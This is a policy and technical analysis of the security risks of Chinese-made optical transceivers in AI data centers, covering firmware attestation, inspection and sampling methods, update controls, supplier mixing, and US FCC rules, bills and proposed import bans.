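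Optical modules don't appear to support SPDM yet. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several network cards and a switch chip that support it, but no modules. CMIS 5.3 defines a way to authenticate a module but no standard command for measuring its firmware. It reserves command numbers for more security functions, so OIF could add such a command. OIF's June 2026 announcement of CMIS 5.4 mentions no new security features, though the group has started a project on encryption inside 1.6T modules.

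Even authentication may take time to spread. OIF's 2025 demonstration of 800 Gb/s modules used equipment based on CMIS versions 4.0 to 5.2, all of which predate the authentication commands (OIF, 2025).

The root of trust doesn't have to be inside the device it checks, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. But a root of trust in the switch couldn't easily check a plug-in module, because the switch normally reaches the module's firmware memory only through the module's own microcontroller. The module would need its own trusted chip or a new connection to its firmware memory.

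The Open Compute Project warns in a document on secure boot that cloud companies can't rely on purchase agreements or attestation alone. It calls for protection at every stage from design to operation.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the programs and libraries in a product's firmware, and a hardware bill of materials lists its physical parts. In July 2026, the FCC asked for comments on whether to require both from companies seeking equipment authorizations. S.O.L.I.D. already requires the software list.

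The maker writes these lists itself, so a hostile maker would leave its implant out. The lists are mainly useful for finding accidental problems. If researchers discover a flaw in a library, for example, the operator can quickly find out which modules use it. Inspectors can also open a module and compare its parts with the hardware list. A buyer can ask for both lists today, since neither requires changing the module.

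### Opening modules and X-raying them

A laboratory can inspect any module without the maker's help. X-rays may show an extra chip or battery inside a closed module, although the metal housing and overlapping parts can hide details. Opening the module gives a clearer view but usually makes it unusable.

Inspectors should look for parts that would make an attack more powerful. For example, a battery and clock could allow an attack to start on a set date, and a large memory chip could store stolen data. A second processor connected to the high-speed lanes would be especially suspicious.

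An altered DSP would be much harder to detect than an extra chip. A laboratory could remove the DSP's layers one by one, photograph them with an electron microscope, and compare the images with a genuine chip or the original design. A large American buyer could ask the chip's designer, usually also American, for help. This inspection would be slow and expensive for the newest chips, and it could still miss subtle changes to transistors.

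Physical inspection is better at finding spying hardware than sabotage firmware, because a microcontroller with malicious firmware looks the same as one without it. To check the firmware, a laboratory has to read the memory directly and compare the contents with an image it built from reviewed source code. Some microcontrollers block such reading, so the purchase contract should require a way to do it.

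### Optical tests

*SerIOS* (Göhring de Magalhães, Nicolescu and Nikdast, 2023) proposes a way to detect attacks on silicon photonics, which are optical circuits built on silicon chips. At startup, the method sends light through the circuit in known configurations and records the power and phase of the light that comes out. It repeats these measurements during operation and raises an alarm if they differ too much from the startup measurements.

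SerIOS detected every attack in simulations and in an FPGA prototype. The attacks disrupted the optical signals, for example by flooding a channel. The added circuits took up less than 15 percent of the complete design's area, and the lowest reported power use was about 200 milliwatts.

This is encouraging for the systems that Göhring de Magalhães and colleagues studied, which include optical AI processors, but it isn't evidence that SerIOS would protect a plug-in module. A dormant implant might not affect the light when SerIOS records its original values. If the implant later switched off the laser, the host would notice without SerIOS. The module maker would also have to build in the detector, and a hostile maker could disable it.

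A buyer can use ordinary laboratory instruments to look for unexpected variations in a module's light. That might expose a module that was already leaking data through those variations, but not a dormant one.

### How many modules to test

Suppose a fraction *p* of a large shipment contains an implant. The chance that *n* randomly chosen modules include at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 percent chance, the buyer needs

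*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

The buyer has to test 299 modules if 1 percent are bad, and 2,995 if 0.1 percent are. At $1,000 each, destroying that many would cost about $300,000 or $3 million, plus laboratory time. A cluster's 500,000 modules would cost about $500 million, so replacing even the larger number of destroyed modules would add only 0.6 percent to that cost.

These figures hold only if the test detects every implant. If it detects only half of them, the buyer must test 598 modules instead of 299. If it can't detect the implant at all, testing more modules doesn't help.

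The buyer also has to choose the modules itself, at random, from every delivery. Otherwise, the maker could send clean modules for testing, or put all the altered ones in a batch that the buyer didn't sample.

Sampling works best against attacks that use many modules. An attacker who wanted to disable a tenth of a cluster would have to alter about a tenth of its modules, and testing 29 at random would give a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A spy might need only one well-placed module, which a random sample would almost certainly miss.

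However, sabotage probably needs only a firmware change, which an ordinary teardown wouldn't reveal. The most useful sampling test is therefore to read the firmware directly from a few hundred modules and compare it with the reviewed version. This could detect even a dormant implant, if the laboratory found all the memory where the maker might have hidden code. It wouldn't cover later updates, so the buyer would have to review each new version before installing it.

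Running a sample in advance could also reveal some triggers. If the operator powers up 300 modules three months before the rest, an implant that counts running hours should make them fail three months before the others. At Meta's average failure rate, about one of the 300 would fail naturally in that time. One failure would therefore mean little, but 30 failures at the same number of hours would be a clear warning. The laboratory can also set some hosts' clocks to a future date in case the implant reads the date from them. Both tests could miss an implant with a more complicated trigger.

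### Limits that don't require trust in the module

#### Control over updates

Because the host starts every standard firmware update, the operator can block updates outside approved maintenance periods. The operator can also require two people to approve each file. An intruder with full control of the switch's software could remove the block, so a filter in separate hardware between the switch's processor and its modules would protect better than a block in that software.

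Hummel goes further and requires devices to block firmware changes after startup. This rules out updating a module while its link keeps running, which some CMIS modules support. An operator following this rule would have to restart modules for each update, which seems reasonable if updates are rare.

The module could also check who is requesting an update. In December 2025 DMTF released a specification that lets a device check whether a requester has permission to use protected functions (DMTF, 2025). Giacometti and Loprieno's *Anti-Theft Protection Enabling Secure Mode on Optical Pluggable Modules* proposes tying each module to particular network equipment and authenticating the commands it receives. This is meant to make stolen modules useless, but it could also keep an intruder from changing the firmware. Both methods rely on the module to enforce the rule, so neither would protect against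 a hostile manufacturer.

#### Keys that the buyer holds

Hummel prefers modules to accept firmware only if both the vendor and the customer have signed it. The maker then can't install new firmware without the buyer's approval, even if an intruder takes over the host. The buyer has to protect its key and review each update, since signing a file without examining it adds little protection. The program that checks the signatures has to be outside the maker's control, or the maker could build in a way to bypass it.

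Buyers could also use their own keys to identify modules. The device identity standard from ISO/IEC/IEEE (2020) lets local administrators add an identity to the one the supplier provides. An operator could add its own identity when it accepts a module and use it later to detect whether someone has swapped the module. The authentication commands in CMIS 5.3 use only the supplier's identity, so CMIS would need an extension to support this.

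#### Protecting the host

The software that reads a module should treat everything it receives as untrusted. It should check every length before copying data, ignore vendor pages it doesn't need, and run with as few privileges as possible. Developers can test it by connecting a device that imitates a module and sends malformed replies. Large operators could share the cost, since many use the same open-source switch software.

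Memory modules in servers offer a useful precedent. Each contains a small chip with settings that the server reads at startup, and bad settings can stop the server from starting. Hummel says that suppliers have not reliably locked these chips, and prefers that the server lock them. Hosts should likewise enforce their own limits on optical modules wherever they can.

The host's designer should also give each module a separate management connection. If several modules share the same two wires, a hostile module might block the others' messages or answer in their place. The switch's management processor should be on a restricted network, so that an attacker who takes it over through a module can't easily reach other machines or the internet.

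Some limits have to be built into the module. S.O.L.I.D. requires hardware limits on power and temperature, so that malicious software can't physically destroy a device. In a module, a fixed limit on laser current could prevent firmware from burning out the laser, though the firmware could still turn the laser off.

#### Monitoring

Large operators can cheaply add security checks to their existing monitoring, such as comparing packet counts and looking for failures that cluster by maker. They should also record every attempt to update a module's firmware. Monitoring can limit an attack that has begun, but it can't find a dormant implant.

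#### Mixing suppliers

Buying from several makers reduces the damage from an undetected implant, but only if the makers are independent. If the Chinese government can direct either Innolight or Eoptolink, it can probably direct both, so splitting an order between them gives little protection. Two brands may also sell modules with the same firmware, so the buyer should ask who wrote it.

The operator should keep each maker's modules together in complete groups of servers, since random mixing would let an attack break more links. It should use the most trusted maker's modules first in network cards, where a failure does the most harm, and in links between sites, where spying is easiest.

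Mixing suppliers means testing more products and probably paying higher prices. One operator can buy mostly from makers outside China, but there isn't enough supply for every operator to do so at once.

### Which measures to use first

The table ranks the measures roughly from cheapest to most expensive for a large operator. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of their costs, so the ranking is a judgment based on how each attack would work.

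| Measure | Cost | Interception | Sabotage | Remote disabling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block unapproved updates | Low | Slight reduction | Stops implants that arrive in unapproved updates | Stops new triggers that arrive the same way |
| Monitor traffic and failures | Low, if the data already exists | Can expose stolen data leaving | Can expose a pattern after failures begin | Speeds up the response |
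| Harden the host and isolate management | Low to moderate | Makes it harder to steal data through the host | Protects the host, but not the module's own link | Makes it harder to spread commands through the host |
| Inspect a random sample | Moderate | Can find widespread spying hardware | Can find clocks and batteries, but not firmware | Can find hidden radios |
| Review source code and compare it with sampled firmware | Moderate | Slight reduction, since spying needs other hardware | Strongest check for a preset trigger | Can find code that waits for a command |
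| Mix independent suppliers | Moderate to high | Fewer links exposed to any one maker | Limits how much fails at once | Limits how much fails at once |
| Require buyer-held keys and independent attestation | High, because it needs new modules | Slight reduction | Blocks unapproved firmware | Blocks unapproved firmware |

An operator should probably start with the first three measures, which also protect against ordinary intruders and faulty modules. After that, the best use of money depends on which harm the operator is trying to prevent. Link encryption protects against interception better than any of these checks. For sabotage, a source review combined with direct firmware comparisons could find an implant before it is used, and mixing suppliers would limit the damage if the review missed it.

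The largest buyers are in a good position to demand source code, readable firmware memory and an independent root of trust. Innolight depends so heavily on a few customers that it would struggle to refuse a joint request from them.

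## What have governments restricted, and would a ban reduce the risk?

The United States does not appear to have banned Chinese optical transceivers as of early December 2026. The FCC now refuses to authorize certain equipment with parts from makers on its Covered List, but neither Innolight nor Eoptolink appears to be on that list. The only evidence of a wider import ban is press reports of a draft, and a bill to ban buying the modules for sensitive government systems has not become law. A ban on new models would do little about spying, which is already difficult, and would reduce the risk of sabotage only slowly, because installed modules would stay in place.

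### What is law

The FCC's power over data center parts comes from its job of preventing radio interference. Almost every digital circuit gives off radio energy, so most electronic products need an FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC can keep a product off the market by refusing to authorize it. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide to the Covered List, calls this method "brutally fast" and hard to undo in court.

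On July 22, 2026, the FCC extended the method from whole devices to their parts. It will no longer authorize a device that contains a "logic-bearing hardware component" from a company on the Covered List if it would refuse the same device made entirely by that company. For example, the FCC already refused Huawei's phone network equipment, and it now also refuses other companies' phone network equipment that contains Huawei chips.

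A component counts as logic-bearing if it uses digital techniques and generates and uses more than 9,000 timing pulses a second, or if it uses radio-frequency energy to process data. The threshold is low because 9 kilohertz is the lowest frequency at which the FCC regulates interference. Housings, connectors, simple resistors and other parts without digital logic don't count. An optical transceiver meets the definition, since even its slow microcontroller runs far above the threshold.

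The definition doesn't name optical transceivers. The FCC mentions them in its discussion as examples that commenters gave, including David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute and the former National Security Council official Chris McGuire. Whether the rule applies to a particular module depends on who made the module and its parts.

The order has three important limits:

- It applies only to components from companies that the Covered List identifies, including their subsidiaries and affiliates. The FCC considered covering every company under a foreign adversary's ownership, control or jurisdiction, which would have included Innolight and Eoptolink. It declined because it had little evidence in support and commenters had described enormous practical problems, but it left the question open.
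- It leaves out software and firmware for now. The FCC cited a lack of support and the difficulty of enforcement. This is a serious gap for modules, because preset sabotage needs only a firmware change.
- It spares equipment that already has an authorization. Companies can keep importing and selling these models, and customers can keep using them.

The rule took effect on October 13, according to *Covered List Roundup* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The following week, the FCC barred two products because they contained parts from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary. According to the alert, manufacturers have to trace their suppliers' ownership themselves because there is no central list of the companies whose components trigger the rule.

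### What is only reported or proposed

Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters in August that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese models. Officials hoped to publish the ban in 2026, and it would take effect on publication. Schuman notes that the sources also said the government could still change or shelve it.

The FCC can add a company to the Covered List only if a source named in the law, such as a national security agency, has made a finding of unacceptable risk. No such finding about Innolight or Eoptolink appears to be public. Innolight is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but that list is separate from the Covered List.

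The FCC was still considering an import ban in November, according to a Tom's Hardware article on Microsoft's lobbying against one. In September, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) and *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026) reported that Chinese modules had escaped new FCC rules. Those were the equipment authorization rules, which are separate from the draft import ban, so the reports don't show that officials had dropped the ban.

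Cignal AI doubts that a ban will happen, noting that the Trump administration exempted optical modules from its 2025 tariffs. After an October 2025 trade truce with China, the Commerce Department also shelved several import restrictions, including one on Chinese data center equipment. This suggests that a ban may depend as much on trade talks as on security findings.

#### The Senate bill

Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a narrower measure on September 25. It would bar the federal government from equipping sensitive systems with transceivers from Innolight or Eoptolink, according to *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (Alper, 2026). The government would have five years to comply, and the secretaries of commerce and defense could add other makers to the ban.

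The bill extends an existing restriction on federal purchases of certain Chinese semiconductors and allows waivers to protect supply or national security. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *McCormick, Fetterman cosponsor bill to prevent Chinese-made optical transceivers from being used* (2026) reports that the sponsors' main technical concern is reprogrammable firmware. The bill covers devices that use the named companies' firmware, software or components, according to the Russian security news site SecurityLab's *Знаете, кто делает две трети оптики для мировых дата-центров?* (2026). In late September the bill was with the Senate's homeland security committee.

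Supporters of the bill warn that Beijing could use the modules to disrupt access to American AI tools and cloud services. But most of those services run in commercial data centers, where the bill would not restrict the modules. It would protect the government's most sensitive networks without removing the wider danger its supporters describe.

A bill that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) announced in June would go further in one respect, by giving the Commerce Department lasting authority to keep technology from foreign adversaries out of AI infrastructure. The authority could cover modules in private data centers, but the department would probably still have to decide whether to restrict them.

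#### Outside the United States

Other governments have rules that could affect modules without singling them out. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires most products with digital parts to meet basic security standards from December 2027, wherever they come from. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors. China took a similar step against the American company Micron in 2023, when it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's memory chips, citing security problems that it didn't describe.

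### The security case for a ban

Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, argues for acting early. Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* quotes him as wanting the supply chain to be "secure from the get-go" as data centers expand. Every new cluster adds modules that would be slow and hard to replace later. This argument can hold without proof that anyone has tampered with a module, provided the chance of tampering is high enough to justify the cost of avoiding it.

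Feith and Sobolik told the FCC that the risks from components are especially pronounced in data centers. Their claim applies more to sabotage than to spying.

McGuire argues that anyone involved in designing or manufacturing a device could compromise its chips, not just the company that assembles it. He therefore wanted the FCC to include software and firmware, and to add the Chinese chipmakers that Congress has already restricted in federal purchasing. He is right about the supply chain, but this also weakens the case for banning only finished modules. A ban on Innolight wouldn't stop tampering by a chip designer, a reseller or someone who intercepts a shipment.

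A better argument for a ban is that buyers can't yet check modules well enough to rule out a dormant implant. A ban would deny the company best placed to add an implant the chance to do so, without anyone having to find one first.

### The security case against a ban

Opponents of a ban mostly argue that the threat is too weak to justify one. Cignal AI sees no real security risk, and network vendors told Fierce Network that stealing data through a module isn't easy. In Schuman's article, the consultant Aman Mahapatra argues that companies would be reacting to headlines if they moved security money from software suppliers and login systems to modules. He is probably right about data theft, since a stolen password usually gives an attacker far more access than a module could. But better passwords wouldn't prevent sabotage, such as a module switching off its laser on a preset date.

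Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026) objects that Washington has offered no evidence that Chinese modules pose a threat. The newspaper belongs to China's science ministry and has an obvious interest, but its statement matches the public record on tampering. Officials could answer that they are trying to prevent an attack and don't need to wait for one. They would still have to explain why they consider the risk high enough to justify restrictions, which they have not yet done publicly.

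The analyst Carmi Levy told Schuman that a ban might be a "performative stunt", and that banning Huawei and ZTE had not made Canada safer. The article gives no evidence for the claim about Canada, and the claim would be hard to test because nobody can count the attacks a ban prevented.

A ban could also make security worse for a time. Schuman expects buyers to rush to stock up before restrictions begin. If they stock up on Chinese modules, more of those modules will end up in data centers.

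A ban could also provoke China to retaliate. The Chinese embassy said that China would respond to any action that harmed its interests, and Cignal AI notes that China's controls on rare earths could cut off materials for lasers and other optical parts. Makers outside China also need these materials, so a ban could cause the sudden loss of modules that it was meant to prevent in the United States.

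Network vendors also warn that a ban would severely slow data center construction, because other makers can't quickly replace Chinese output.

### What a ban would reach

#### Modules already in use

A Covered List entry normally blocks only new authorizations. In October 2025 the FCC created a procedure for also stopping imports and sales of models it had authorized before they became covered, but customers could keep using the ones they had. Removing installed modules would require a different legal order and, judging by the Huawei program, a lot of money.

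If 60 percent of an operator's modules were Chinese when a ban stopped it from buying more, and it replaced a fifth of all its modules each year regardless of maker, 31 percent would still be Chinese after three years. In the worst case, all of these would have implants with the same trigger date. An attack at that point would break 52 percent of the operator's links if it mixed makers at random, down from 84 percent when the ban began. If both ends of each link had the same maker, the attack would break 31 percent, down from 60 percent. The ban would reduce the damage, but the operator would still lose a large part of the cluster. A new cluster built without Chinese modules would benefit immediately.

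The draft that Reuters describes would work more slowly, because it covers only new models. Chinese makers could keep selling their existing models, though for how long would depend on what counts as "new". Cignal AI thinks the term would certainly include revised and cheaper versions of 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s modules, which makers release often. It forecasts that the next generation, at 3.2 Tb/s, will enter production in 2028.

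If the FCC banned these modules, it would have to choose, as with inverters, between letting Chinese makers keep supplying firmware and leaving known flaws unfixed. The agency's 2025 rules would have blocked security updates for drones and routers that later became covered, so it waived those rules for the updates until 2029. A waiver would be safer for modules than for inverters, because operators install module updates themselves.

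#### Chinese-owned factories abroad

An entry naming Innolight would cover its modules from both Thailand and China. It should also cover TeraHop, Innolight's overseas arm, because the FCC counts subsidiaries and affiliates. Cignal AI asks what would happen if Cisco relabeled an Innolight module. The module should still count as Innolight's, because the FCC's 2025 rules on who "produced" a device aim to prevent evasion through rebranding.

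A licensed design would be a harder case. If an American company licensed a design and its firmware from Innolight and hired Fabrinet to build the modules in Thailand, Innolight might not count as the producer, even though the modules would still run its code.

#### Chinese parts in Western modules

The July order would already limit some of these parts if the government listed their makers. It would exempt lenses and housings, which is sensible because they can't run code. Bare lasers would probably be exempt for the same reason. The order would allow a Chinese microcontroller in a Western module unless the microcontroller's maker was on the list.

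The vendors who spoke to Fierce Network didn't know whether the draft ban would cover only finished modules or also their components. For security, the most important parts to cover are the microcontroller, the DSP and the firmware that runs on them. A rule covering every Chinese part would make buyers trace thousands of harmless items, and might leave them less time to check the important ones.

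#### Co-packaged optics

The effect on switches would depend mostly on how the Covered List entry was worded. If the entry named only "optical transceivers" made by Innolight, it might not apply to a switch with Innolight's optical parts built in, because a switch isn't a transceiver. If it named all of Innolight's communications equipment, the component order would also apply to other companies' switches that contained Innolight's logic-bearing parts.

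Cignal AI expects a ban on new designs to cover detachable laser units for co-packaged optics if they are assembled in China. These units supply steady light, and the switch adds the data afterward. A compromised unit therefore couldn't read the traffic, but it could cut off the light to several links at once.

### Which kind of rule would work best?

A rule based on the maker fits the threat fairly well, because the maker writes the firmware and a state can pressure the maker wherever its factories are. But the government has to keep a list of restricted companies up to date and trace who really made each product. The rule also does nothing about tampering with modules from companies that aren't on the list.

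A rule based on place of production fits the threat poorly. Cignal AI considers such rules easy to avoid, since Chinese makers are already adding capacity in Southeast Asia. The FCC could prevent this by restricting all foreign-made modules, as it has done with inverters and some other products. Squire Patton Boggs explains that under the inverter rules, a product generally avoids the "foreign-produced" label only if it is built in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65 percent of its component costs. A module that an American company assembled in Malaysia would fail this test. Even one assembled in Texas might fail, because its DSP is expensive and usually made in Taiwan.

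Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology industry group, objects that such rules treat equipment from close allies like equipment from adversaries. The FCC has also had trouble defining product categories. Within two weeks of listing foreign drones, it had to exempt some because the restriction was too broad, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*.

Exemptions could soften a rule based on where a product is made, but they aren't mainly a test of security. According to *Covered List Roundup*, a company seeking a conditional approval has to commit to moving production of the product to the United States. This would reduce dependence on foreign factories over time, but it wouldn't show whether the module's firmware was safe.

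A third option is to require security features and tests from every supplier. Flavio Villanustre of LexisNexis Risk Solutions told Schuman that testing and quality controls would be "a far more reasonable approach" than a ban. A rule for modules could require makers to submit their source code for review, let laboratories read the firmware memory directly, and block updates that the buyer has not approved. This would also help against outside hackers and careless makers, which a ban on Chinese modules would not.

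Such a rule would need independent laboratories to test modules. If makers tested their own, as the European law allows for most products, a hostile one could lie. Makers would also need time to add features that current modules lack, and the rule wouldn't reduce dependence on Chinese factories.

| Question | Rule based on maker | Rule based on place | Security rule for every supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
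| Innolight module made in Thailand | Covered if Innolight is listed | Missed if the rule covers only China | Covered |
| American company's module made in China | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Western module with Innolight firmware | Missed unless the rule includes firmware | Depends on the factory | Covered, if the review includes all firmware |
| Preset trigger from a hostile maker | Prevented in new modules from listed makers | Prevented only if the rule covers that maker's factories | May be found in testing |
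| Tampering during shipping | No protection | No protection | Some protection |
| Dependence on Chinese supply | Reduced over time | Reduced if production leaves China | Not reduced |

Combining a ban for sensitive government systems with firmware checks and supplier limits for commercial clusters would probably reduce the risk more than a general import ban. Banning modules from certain makers is reasonable for sensitive government systems, because they need far fewer modules and the Senate bill allows five years to find other suppliers. For commercial clusters, regulators could require independent firmware checks and limit the share of links that depend on makers from any one country. If that limit were 30 percent and the modules at both ends of each link came from the same country, a simultaneous attack through one country's modules would leave at least 70 percent of the links working.
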